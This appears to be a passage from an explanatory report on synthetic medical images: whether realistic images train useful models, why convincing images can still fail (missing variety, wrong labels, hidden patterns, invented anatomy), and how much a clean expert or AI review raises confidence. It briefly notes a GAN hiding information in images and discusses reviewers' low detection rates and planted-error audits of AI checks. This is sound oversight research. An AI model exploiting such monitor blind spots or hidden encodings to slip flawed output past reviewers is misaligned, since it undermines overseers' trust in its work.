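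Çağlar and Temizel emphasise a different pair of image sets. People rated images from South Korea as more realistic than images from California and Nevada, but a model did worse on the Korean ones. However, both sets contain real images, and the researchers used them for testing, not training. The result shows that a model can struggle to label realistic-looking scenes, but it doesn't show whether realistic images are good to learn from.

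The U-Net GAN images had the lowest realism rating of the four sets and were by far the worst to train on alone. Yet when the researchers added them to the real images, the F1 score rose slightly, from 76.5 to 77.6, so images that are a poor substitute for real data can still be a useful supplement to it.

### Replacing real images and adding to them

The difference between replacing real images and adding to them also appears across the medical literature. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones, with a median Dice score change of –10.2%. A model that scores 0.80 when trained on real images would score roughly 0.70 when trained only on synthetic ones.

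Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped a little. The median improvement was 4.3% in accuracy, 4.0% in AUROC and 1.2% in Dice score. These figures may be too high, since researchers are more likely to publish a method that works, and the reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias. Simpler methods might achieve the same gains. When Skandarani and colleagues added synthetic images to real heart scans, the Dice score rose from 0.89 to 0.90, but rotating, shifting and flipping the real scans also gave 0.90.

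The review's medians show how useful synthetic images tend to be, but because only 50 of the 160 studies included any human readers, they can't show whether the more realistic images were more useful.

Whether realism matters depends partly on the task. Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CheXGenBench*, compared 11 image generators on chest X-rays. They had no human readers and measured realism with an automatic score. For each generator, they added its images to a set of real ones and trained models for three jobs:

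- **Detecting disease.** Adding 20,000 synthetic X-rays to 20,000 real ones raised the average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.76. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had a poor realism score, helped as much as those from Sana, which had the best.
- **Outlining the collarbones.** With 3,000 real X-rays, the Dice score was 0.669. Adding 3,000 images from Stable Diffusion 2, the generator with the worst realism score, lowered it to 0.537. Adding images from Pixart Sigma, which had the second-best realism score, left it almost unchanged at 0.671.
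- **Writing radiology reports.** On a measure of agreement with radiologists' reports, the score went from 0.21 to 0.19 with Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and to 0.26 with Sana's.

So less realistic images helped with detecting disease but hurt outlining and report writing. The researchers suspect that a classifier can rely on large shapes, while the other two tasks need fine texture that weaker generators blur.

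Realism mattered more for detecting disease when synthetic images replaced real ones. In Dutt and colleagues' results, training only on Pixart Sigma's images gave an average AUROC of about 0.71 across the 14 labels, close to the 0.73 from real images. Training only on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had one of the worst realism scores, gave about 0.64.

The performance lost by training on synthetic images also depends on the number of diagnoses. In DuMont Schütte and colleagues' experiments, the loss shrank as the team reduced the label combinations from 20 to 2 for chest X-rays and from 10 to 2 for brain scans. The same generator can therefore look adequate or inadequate depending on how many conditions its images have to represent.

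### Automatic realism scores

Human readers are expensive, so most developers judge realism with a formula. The usual one is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of synthetic images with a set of real ones:

1. A neural network called Inception, trained on everyday photographs, turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe its visual features.
2. For each set, the developers calculate the average of every feature (written m) and how the features vary together (a table of numbers written C).
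3. They combine the two summaries into one distance:

FID = |m_real − m_gen|² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^½),

where Tr means the sum of the numbers along a table's diagonal. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in spread. If the feature averages 10 in real images with a standard deviation of 3, and 12 in synthetic images with a standard deviation of 2, the FID is 2² + 1² = 5. Lower is better, and 0 means that the two summaries match.

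FID often matches people's impressions of ordinary photographs, but it can be a very poor guide to usefulness. On liver CT, Skandarani and colleagues measured an FID of 29.1 for StyleGAN and 47.6 for SPADE. Lower is better, yet StyleGAN's images gave a Dice score of only 0.36, against 0.61 for SPADE's. On heart MRI, the GAN with the worst FID of the six produced the third most useful images. On the retina photographs, SPADE had a nearly perfect FID of 1.09, which the team took as a sign that it had memorised its small training set.

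FID can also penalise changes that hardly matter to people. Çağlar and Temizel compared two sets of real satellite images from Türkiye and got an FID of 2.1. When they rotated, slightly shifted and rescaled the images in one set, the FID rose to 36.5, although people still recognised 94% of the altered scenes. By FID, the altered real images were much less realistic than StyleGAN3's synthetic ones, which scored 16.9.

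One remedy is to replace Inception with a network trained on the relevant kind of image. Dutt and colleagues used one trained on 838,000 X-rays. They report that a generator's FID rank correlates with its usefulness rank at 0.77 for detecting disease and 0.78 for outlining, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. However, some of these ranks don't match the paper's other results. For detecting disease, Stable Diffusion 3.5 is ranked above Stable Diffusion 2, although its images led to a lower average AUROC (0.73 against 0.75). Ranking the generators by the published scores gives a correlation below 0.5 for detecting disease and about 0.9 for outlining. These correlations fit the rest of the results better, since images from weak generators improved detection but made outlining worse.

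Progress in image generation doesn't guarantee better training data either. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose generators released between 2022 and 2025 on everyday objects and animals. Newer generators followed instructions better, and the researchers considered their images more attractive and realistic, but classifiers trained on those images did worse on real photographs. Models that locate objects in a picture showed a similar decline. They scored 20.2 when trained on real photographs, 11.9 when trained on images from a 2022 generator, and 3.1 when trained on images from an August 2025 generator.

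No human readers took part in that study, so the claim that the newer images look more real rests on general impressions. The decline appeared when the researchers gave the generators only the name of an object. Detailed descriptions of real photographs improved the results considerably, especially for the generators that had done badly with names alone. Adamkiewicz and colleagues blame the decline partly on a loss of variety, which a person looking at one image at a time would have trouble noticing.

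### How closely realism and usefulness are related

Synthetic images that look real are sometimes also useful. *FreeTumor* (2025) describes a system that inserts synthetic tumours into CT scans. Thirteen radiologists distinguished these from real tumours with only 60.8% accuracy, and adding them to the training data made models better at recognising real tumours. But the synthetic tumours supplemented real ones, so the result doesn't show that they could replace them.

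DuMont Schütte and colleagues' synthetic chest X-rays looked less real and were less useful for training a classifier at higher resolution. At 128 by 128 pixels, radiologists could not tell them from real ones. At 512 by 512, radiologists were right 71.0% of the time, and training on synthetic images hurt the classifier's performance more. The GAN drew pacemakers, tubes and other devices poorly, and these were easier to see at the higher resolution. "Support devices" was also one of the classifier's labels, so the same flaw could both reveal that an image was synthetic and mislead the classifier.

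Only a few of these experiments measured both how well experts recognised a kind of synthetic medical image and how much a model lost by training on it alone:

| Images | Experts' accuracy | Loss from synthetic training |
|---|---|---|
| Brain CT, DuMont Schütte and colleagues | 53% | 0.065 AUROC |
| Heart MRI, Skandarani and colleagues | 60% | 0.02 Dice |
| Chest X-rays, DuMont Schütte and colleagues | 71% | 0.021 AUROC |
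| Chest X-rays, Peng and colleagues | 76% | 0.031 and 0.053 AUROC |

The largest loss is in the first row, where the experts were least able to recognise the synthetic images. If realism were a good guide to usefulness, the losses would grow from the top of the table to the bottom. Four rows can't establish a trend in either direction, especially since they mix different organs, tasks and resolutions. But they show that the loss can be substantial when experts fail to recognise images as synthetic and small when they succeed.

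Realism and usefulness for training are most closely related when image quality is low. The least realistic satellite images were by far the worst to train on alone, and the chest X-ray generators with the worst FIDs harmed outlining the most. Checking realism can therefore help a developer reject a bad generator. It is much less useful for predicting which of several generators with convincing images will train the better model, or whether any of them can replace real scans.

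## Why can an image convince an expert and still fail in use?

Even when experts can't tell synthetic images from real ones, a model trained on the synthetic images can perform poorly. This can happen because the dataset lacks some of the variety in real data, its labels don't match its images, it contains patterns that people can't see, or the generator invented or erased some of the anatomy.

### A distance that depends on the test

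A distinguisher is any person, program or test that tries to tell two sources of data apart. Suppose it gives every image x a score D(x) between 0 and 1. A radiologist in a visual Turing test gives a score of 1 for "synthetic" and 0 for "real". The difference between the average scores for the two sources shows how well the distinguisher separates them. For radiologists, this difference is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. It was 0.60 in *Eyes Tell the Truth*.

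Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, extend this to a whole set F of distinguishers. The distance between two sources is the largest difference that any member of F finds:

d_F(real, synthetic) = max over D in F of | average D(x) on real images − average D(x) on synthetic images |.

If this distance is 0.02, no distinguisher in F gives the two sources average scores more than 0.02 apart. A distinguisher outside F might still separate them perfectly. Even a distance of zero doesn't mean the two sources are identical unless F can detect every possible difference between them.

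Whether experts can spot an AI-generated image can depend on how much of it they see. In *A large-scale internal validation study of unsupervised virtual trichrome staining technologies*, four pathologists compared images of liver tissue stained with a real dye to images in which a program had imitated the dye. None could reliably tell the two apart in crops of 256 by 256 pixels, although two came close to the usual threshold for significance. One could at 512 by 512 pixels, and two could at 1,024 by 1,024. The program was the same each time, but a larger crop gave the pathologists more chances to find a mistake.

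Being indistinguishable is enough when the downstream task is itself a test in F. Suppose a developer will choose one model from some family of models. Let each model's score on a labelled image be 1 if it gets the diagnosis wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and suppose F contains all of these scores. Then no model's error rate on real images differs from its error rate on synthetic ones by more than d, the distance between the two sources. Call the best model on synthetic images s and the best model on real images r. It follows that

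error of s on real ≤ error of s on synthetic + d ≤ error of r on synthetic + d ≤ error of r on real + 2d.

The middle step holds because no model does better on synthetic images than s. If d is 0.01, choosing the model on synthetic images lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points, provided there are enough images to identify the best model.

A visual Turing test offers no such guarantee, because a radiologist who sorts images into real and synthetic doesn't calculate the error of every model someone might train on them. The guarantee itself covers only the average error, so a model could miss every case of a disease that affects 2% of patients and still be only two percentage points worse overall.

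### How few images can fool a discriminator

The discriminator in a GAN has limits too. Its capacity depends on its number of parameters, p, which are the values that training adjusts. Arora and colleagues proved that a generator can keep the distance below ε for all discriminators of this size while producing only about p log p / ε² different images. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pick m real images at random, and let the generator produce only those, each equally often.
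2. For any one discriminator, the average score on the m images is probably close to the average on all real images, just as a poll of m people is probably close to the view of the whole population. The chance of being off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²).
3. Discriminators with almost the same parameters give almost the same scores, so only a limited number are effectively different. That number grows roughly exponentially with p.
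4. Once m reaches about p log p / ε², the chance in step 2 is so small that it remains small when added up over all of these discriminators.

Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its size is what limits it.

For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, the bound is about 1.4 billion images, leaving out a constant factor. The theorem shows that training against such a discriminator doesn't force a generator to produce more variety than this, even though the number of possible faces or chests is practically unlimited. It doesn't show that the output of real GANs lacks variety, because 1.4 billion images is far more than any hospital has.

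Arora and colleagues suggest that people may have the same weakness. If the visual cortex works like a network of moderate size, images could look realistic to us even though the generator hasn't learned the real distribution. Even if this speculation about the brain is wrong, a radiologist who sees only 100 images can't learn much about a generator's variety.

Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* to test whether GANs produce too few different images. In a group of just 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above 50%. More generally, if a generator produces N different images equally often, the chance of at least one repeat in a batch of s images is about 1 − e^(−s²/2N), so repeats become likely once s is close to the square root of N.

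Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs by eye. For two of the GANs, a batch of about 400 faces contained a pair of near-duplicates at least half the time. This suggests that these GANs could produce fewer than about 400² = 160,000 different faces, though they were trained on more than 200,000 photographs. A third GAN needed batches of about 1,000 to produce near-duplicates as often, which suggests about a million different faces.

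Arora and Zhang also tested the GAN that made the most realistic small pictures of animals and vehicles at the time. They found repeats in batches of 50 generated cars, so the GAN probably produced only about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 real ones in the dataset. The repeated pictures weren't copies of training images. In a rough experiment on faces, larger discriminators led to more variety, up to a point, as the theorem would suggest.

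The birthday test can mislead when some images are much more common than others. If one image makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 will contain it at least twice about 61% of the time, however varied the rest is. Arora and Zhang reasonably count this as a failure of the generator too. Their GANs date from 2017 or earlier and made no medical images. Developers don't train diffusion models against a discriminator, so the theorem doesn't apply to how much variety their training produces. But it still limits what a small network can detect when used to check their output.

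### Findings that never appear

A dataset can contain millions of different images and still leave out something important. Suppose 2% of real scans show a particular finding, and a generator never draws it. A reader shown 50 real scans would see no example of it 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36), so its absence from 50 synthetic scans would not raise suspicion. But 10,000 synthetic scans would give a model no examples of the finding to train on, whereas 10,000 real scans would contain about 200.

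If a finding appears in one real scan out of 50, a reader would have to look at 149 real scans for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If it appears in one out of 1,000, a reader of 50 real scans would see none 95% of the time. In both cases, every synthetic scan could be flawless, because the fault is in the collection as a whole.

Coverage is the share of the variety in real data that a synthetic dataset reproduces. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) measures it separately from realism. It uses a neural network trained on about 1.35 million radiology images to turn each scan into a list of numbers, so that similar scans lie close together. A real scan counts as covered if at least one synthetic scan is no farther from it than its fifth-nearest real neighbour.

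They compared several sets of 500 images with 500 real brain MRI slices, each from a different person. The distance in the table measures how much each set as a whole differs from the real slices, so lower is better.

| Comparison set | Distance from real slices | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Real slices from other people | 0 | 97.0% |
| Slices from a diffusion model | 0.073 | 38.4% |
| Slices from a weaker MRI generator | 0.216 | 0.2% |
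| Synthetic chest CT | 0.398 | 0% |

The diffusion model's slices were closer to the real slices than those of any other synthetic set, but they covered only 38.4% of the real slices. (The paper's abstract wrongly attributes both results to a set of real scans.) Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model's slices are individually plausible but not varied enough.

That is probably part of the explanation, but coverage also falls when all the synthetic images differ slightly from real ones in the same way. The weaker generator made a different type of MRI from the real slices, which may explain much of its 0.2% coverage. Coverage also depends on the number of images. When the researchers removed 80% of the diffusion model's slices, coverage fell to 15.2%, so generating more than 500 slices might have raised it. They didn't train a diagnostic model on the slices, so the experiment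 doesn't show how much the missing variety would matter in use.

Some measures of variety can move in the wrong direction. Recall, a widely used one, rose from 0.086 to 0.308 as the researchers removed those slices. Recall is based on a neighbourhood around each synthetic image that reaches to its nearest synthetic neighbours. With fewer images, the neighbourhoods grow and take in more real scans. Nishankar and colleagues avoid this by drawing the neighbourhoods around the real scans instead.

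### Images with the wrong labels

If someone swapped all the labels in a collection of real head CTs, so that every haemorrhage was labelled "healthy" and every healthy brain "haemorrhage", no radiologist could tell the images from real ones, because they are real. Coverage would also be perfect. But a model trained on them would learn to give reversed answers, so if it would have reached an AUROC of 0.90 with the correct labels, it would get about 0.10.

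A distinguisher, however skilled, can't detect this fault from the images alone, because it also needs their labels. This is why readers in Schuit and colleagues' study could perform at chance when picking out synthetic chest X-rays and still find, in a separate task, that most of the GAN's "lung opacity" images showed no opacity.

Real generators rarely get every label wrong, and a model can often learn despite occasional random errors, but systematic errors are more harmful. If a generator draws large haemorrhages correctly but omits small ones from images still labelled as haemorrhages, a model trained on those images learns that a brain with no visible bleeding can have that label, and it never learns what a small haemorrhage looks like.

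### Patterns that people cannot see

A program can also pick up differences that people miss. Nishankar and colleagues say their real and synthetic brain slices are hard to tell apart by eye, although they didn't test this with readers. They scored each slice by its distance from the average real slice, using features extracted by three networks. The AUROC for separating real from synthetic slices was 0.555 and 0.582 with two general-purpose networks, not much better than guessing, but 0.819 with a network trained on radiology images. The images and scoring rule were the same, so the gap in AUROC came from what each network could represent.

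Such differences can harm training because a model learns whatever separates the groups in its training data. Suppose a generator leaves a slightly smoother texture whenever it draws a tumour. A model could score well on synthetic scans by detecting the texture instead of the tumour, and then fail on real patients, whose tumours lack that texture.

Networks can put information into images where people wouldn't look for it. CycleGAN, a GAN that translates one kind of image into another and back again, can encode the information it needs for the return trip in the translated image. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) points this out, citing a paper titled "CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography". But not every hidden pattern does damage. A faint texture that appears equally in healthy and diseased scans would reveal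 that they are synthetic without helping a model predict the label. It is unclear how much of the drop in performance from training on synthetic scans comes from hidden patterns.

### Invented and erased anatomy

The clearest examples of invented anatomy come from programs that alter or complete a real patient's image, because researchers can compare the result with the patient's actual anatomy. Cohen and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn one type of brain MRI into another. Half of the source images showed tumours, and the team varied the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100%. The program removed tumours when all the target images showed healthy brains, and added tumours to healthy brains when all the target images showed tumours.

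This follows from how a GAN learns. If the discriminator's real examples are all healthy brains, a tumour is a sign that an image is fake, so the generator learns to remove tumours to make its images look realistic.

Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, since few developers would train on a collection with no tumours. They also judged the results with a classifier that was 80% accurate, rather than with doctors. They warned against diagnosing patients from translated images but didn't object to using them as training data. The same fault could still do harm in training, because a developer who kept the original label would have a tumour-free image marked "tumour".

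Efforts to speed up MRI are another example. A scanner collects data slowly, so researchers measure only part of it and have a neural network reconstruct the full image. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which eight groups did this with a quarter or an eighth of the usual data. Some of the finalists' brain images contained blood vessels that didn't exist, and one had a false groove or vessel on the brain's surface. In other cases, a network had turned an abnormality into what looked like normal anatomy.

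These images scored highly on SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images are. SSIM was a good guide to overall quality. In 16 of 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best ranking. But a small false vessel changes so few pixels that it barely affects the score. The radiologists had the full scan for comparison, so the competition doesn't show whether they would have caught the errors without it.

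More recent work has found the same weakness in SSIM and two other standard measures. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday et al. (2026) deliberately provoked false structures in reconstructed scans. The scores of faithful and false reconstructions overlapped almost completely on all three measures.

Better training can't fully solve this problem. Suppose two patients differ only by a small lesion, and a shortened scan gives the same measurements for both. A program that works from those measurements must produce the same image for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrates this by pasting details into images that hardly changed the measurements. The reconstructions generally looked like the original images, without the added details. A network trained on real anatomy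 fills such gaps with something plausible, so a reader has little reason to doubt the result.

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration found similar errors in CT. They reduced the resolution of CT images by a factor of four and used a GAN to restore it. One restored image showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop. It looked like normal anatomy, and the mistake was clear only when the image was compared with the original.

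Their method automates that comparison by dividing both images into small patches and checking how fine the detail gets before the patches stop matching. On 188 images from one patient, it flagged 3.7% of patches when the images had the same smooth processing as the GAN's training data and 6.5% when they had sharper processing. Kc and colleagues attribute the increase to the unfamiliar data. But a second GAN, which they describe as trained on sharp images, also had more flagged patches on sharp images (7.5%) than on smooth ones (4.2%). Sharp images may therefore be harder to restore, whatever the training data.

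Experts can miss such errors when they have no original to compare with. In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked three pathologists to rate computer-stained kidney and lung tissue. The pathologists accepted some images in which cell nuclei were missing. In a separate case, from a patient rejecting a transplanted lung, a poorly trained program left out many of the immune cells that indicate rejection. The image looked well stained, but it could have led a pathologist to conclude there was no rejection.

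Huang and colleagues' program, AQuA, rejected all 61 kidney images and all 40 lung images that came from poorly trained staining programs. They call this superhuman, but the comparison with pathologists favours AQuA because they had trained it to recognise such images, while the pathologists rated how well the nuclei and other parts of the tissue were stained. Nobody asked the pathologists to look for missing cells, which they would have struggled to do without the chemically stained slide. The result shows that experts can approve an image's quality and still miss errors that matter for the diagnosis, but it does not show that AQuA is better at diagnosis.

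### Checking more than realism

Automatic realism scores don't reliably catch the flaws that experts miss. When Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) distorted the edges of tumours and made other local changes to brain MRI in *Metrics that Matter*, nearly all the scores they tested barely changed. The scores' rankings of three types of generator also didn't match how well a segmentation model performed on the generators' images.

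In November 2026, another FDA team released a toolkit called ScoreCard that checks synthetic datasets for several kinds of fault. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, organise it around seven properties:

- **Congruence:** how closely the features of synthetic images match those of real ones.
- **Coverage:** how much of the real variety they span.
- **Constraint:** whether they obey known rules, such as plausible skull shapes. The violation rate is the share of images that break at least one rule.
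- **Completeness:** whether the dataset includes the information its users need, such as patients' ages.
- **Consistency:** whether completeness is similar across groups of patients.
- **Comprehension:** how well the documentation explains where the data came from and how to use them.
- **Compliance:** whether the dataset follows regulations and institutional policies, which the toolkit leaves to its provider.

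The toolkit found different problems in different datasets. Synthetic tissue images matched real ones fairly well, but 44% of their accompanying information was missing, compared with 12% for the real images. Two sets of synthetic mammograms had overlaps of 0.76 and 0.41 with real American mammograms, where 1 would be complete overlap. A set of simulated head CTs varied far less in brightness than real scans.

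Some of these checks are weaker than their names suggest. In the tissue example, the constraint check mostly counted images whose colour or brightness fell outside the range of 16 real images, so an image with normal colours but missing cells could pass. Completeness measures whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is correct. To measure coverage, the toolkit draws one boundary around the real images and another around the synthetic ones, then calculates how much the two areas overlap. A disease missing from the middle of the synthetic area wouldn't reduce the overlap. Kahaki and colleagues are still studying whether any of the scores predict how well a model trained on the images will perform.

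## How much should "no flaw found" raise confidence?

When a reviewer looks for errors in an output and finds none, confidence that the output is correct should rise. The increase is usually small, given the detection rates researchers have measured in human experts. Someone who was 80% sure before the review should typically end up less than 90% sure.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean review

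The detection rate, s, is the probability that a reviewer flags an output that is in fact flawed. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the reviewer flags an output that is in fact sound. A sound output therefore gets a clean review with probability 1 − f, and a flawed one with probability 1 − s. The likelihood ratio of a clean review is

LR = (1 − f) / (1 − s).

Finding no flaw multiplies the odds that the output is correct by this ratio. An initial confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If s is 0.5 and f is 0.1, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the odds become 7.2 to 1, or about 88%.

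The same calculation can be done with counts. Of 1,000 outputs, 800 are correct and 200 are flawed. The reviewer passes 720 of the correct ones and 100 of the flawed ones, so 720 of the 820 that pass (88%) are correct.

Here is how the result changes with the detection rate, starting from 80% and keeping f at 0.1:

| Detection rate (s) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
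| 10% | 1 | 80% |
| 25% | 1.2 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 97% |
| 99% | 90 | 99.7% |

In the top row, the reviewer flags flawed outputs no more often than sound ones, so a clean review shouldn't change our confidence. The ratio rises slowly at first and then steeply, because it depends on the share of flaws the reviewer misses. Raising detection from 25% to 50% cuts misses by a third, while raising it from 90% to 99% cuts them by nine-tenths.

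The final confidence depends heavily on the share of outputs that were correct before review. If that share was only 30%, a clean review from the reviewer with a 50% detection rate would raise the probability that an output is correct to 44%, so it would still probably be wrong.

A visual Turing test measures how often readers recognise synthetic images, so its result shouldn't be used as s, the rate at which readers notice errors. That rate could be lower or higher. Schuit and colleagues' readers, for example, noticed missing lung opacities in X-rays that they could hardly tell from real ones.

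### How often experts catch errors

The best-known measurements come from medical journals. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

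Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. They sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and found that training may slightly improve error detection.

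These are rates per error, whereas s in the formula is a rate per output. A reviewer with a 25% chance of catching each serious error, independently of the others, would find at least one in 90% of papers that contain eight (1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90). So s is 25% only for an output with a single error, which is harder for reviewers to catch and perhaps the more relevant case for polished AI outputs.

Even the 90% is probably too high, because reviewers vary in how many errors they catch. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors that Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found in the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4, so some reviewers evidently found many errors while others found few or none.

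Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objects to counting errors at all. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she describes a review she wrote as an unwitting participant in a BMJ experiment of this kind. She told the BMJ that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to write a fuller report, but the editors never asked for one. A count would give her three out of eight, although her verdict on the paper was right. She argues that the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as spotting errors, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement.

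Reviewers who reject a bad paper have a good defence for missing some of its errors, since they may have stopped looking once they had enough reason to reject it. Reviewers who were willing to see the paper published can't have stopped for that reason, and they write the clean reviews. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a study assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Part of that gap is automatic, since finding a serious error is a reason to reject.

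Detection also depends on what reviewers are looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, and added a picture of a gorilla to the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. The experiment shows that experts who are good at finding one thing can overlook something far more conspicuous that they aren't looking for. Because a gorilla isn't a medical error, the experiment is a poor guide to how often radiologists miss disease.

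Fewer studies measure how well people catch errors in AI output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored the videos themselves, then saw the judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the judge could be wrong, but didn't mention the tampering.

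The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were roughly right. They were therefore 1.6 times as likely to agree with a roughly right score as with a planted error (a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.56), so their agreement raises 80% confidence in a score to 87%. They caught 29% of two-point changes, 41% of three-point changes and 55% of four-point changes, which partly supports Greenhalgh's view that experts are better on what matters most. But they still missed 45% of the four-point changes, which turn the worst possible score into the best or the reverse.

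Some of these misses may be reasonable differences of opinion, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the judge's scores. Dong and colleagues tried to limit this problem by dropping planted errors on which expert opinion was unclear.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another medical study, in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies were already in the trial reports rather than planted for the study. Missing information may be harder to notice than a mistake on the page, which could explain why this rate is lower than the others.

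Excluding the gorilla result, these detection rates run from about 20% to 55%. At those rates, and with a false-alarm rate of 10%, a clean review would raise confidence from 80% to between 82% and 89%. None of the experiments involved synthetic scans, so a radiologist's detection rate for invented anatomy could fall outside the 20% to 55% range.

### What extra reviewers add

Adding reviewers helps a lot if they miss different things. Suppose three reviewers each have a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so three clean reviews give a ratio of 1.8³ = 5.8, which raises 80% confidence to 96%. However, 27% of sound outputs will get at least one false alarm.

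If the three reviewers have the same blind spots and always reach the same verdict, the second and third reviews add no information, and confidence stays at 88%.

Reviewers can miss the same flaws without conferring or thinking alike, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The average detection rate is still 50%, but all three reviewers now miss a flaw 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if every flaw were equally hard to find. Three clean reviews therefore raise confidence to only 89%. Ten clean reviews would also raise it to only 89%, because the first three have already ruled out the easy flaws, and reviewers flag outputs with hard flaws no more often than they flag sound ones.

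Dong and colleagues found a real case in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narration places DNA replication in a stage called prophase I, but replication happens earlier, before the division begins. The AI judge flagged the mistake, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video on their own. One of them commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

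If each expert's chance of catching the flaw had been an independent 44%, all 12 would have missed it about once in 1,000 times. This is only illustrative, because the 44% comes from a different task and the researchers picked out this example afterwards. But the obvious explanation is that the experts shared a gap in their knowledge, so recruiting 12 more with the same background would probably not have helped.

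Repeated checks by the same AI reviewer can be correlated too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) ran each of four AI code-review set-ups three times on each of eight test cases with planted defects. In 21 of the 32 combinations of set-up and case, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it. If the runs were independent and each set-up's average success rate applied to every case, we would expect about 14.

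Whether the runs count as independent also affects the statistics. One set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating the runs as independent, Kwon calculated that a gap at least this large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time. Treating the eight cases as the independent units raised that to 6.25%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

A second reviewer is most useful when they check in a different way from the first or know different things. Someone who recalculates the figures in a report will catch mistakes that another careful reading would miss.

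### Estimating the detection rate with planted errors

To use any of these formulas, an overseer needs an estimate of s for the reviewers and outputs in question. The most direct method is to plant errors:

1. Take a set of outputs that are known to be sound, and insert one known error into each of some of them.
2. Mix the altered outputs with the unaltered ones and send them all for review in the usual way.
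3. The share of altered outputs that reviewers flag estimates s, and the share of unaltered outputs that they flag estimates f.

A useful estimate of the detection rate requires many planted errors. If the true rate is 50%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 96 independent reviews of altered outputs. Even a reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 planted errors might have a true detection rate of only about 90%.

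A bigger problem is that invented errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, measured both. They studied a system in which a language model answers questions by writing database queries, and automatic checks decide whether to show each answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. Some checks are fixed rules, such as requiring every table in the query to exist. Others rely on a second AI model's judgement.

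The researchers took correct answers and planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. The system withheld every answer with one of the four kinds of error that the fixed rules cover, and 70% to 90% of the answers with errors that the AI-based checks cover. But it withheld only 43.7% of the answers that the model got wrong on its own.

It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so the likelihood ratio for an answer it didn't withhold was 0.643/0.563 = 1.14, which raises 80% confidence to 82%. Using the average s from the planted errors, about 89%, would have given a ratio of 5.7 and raised the same 80% to 96%.

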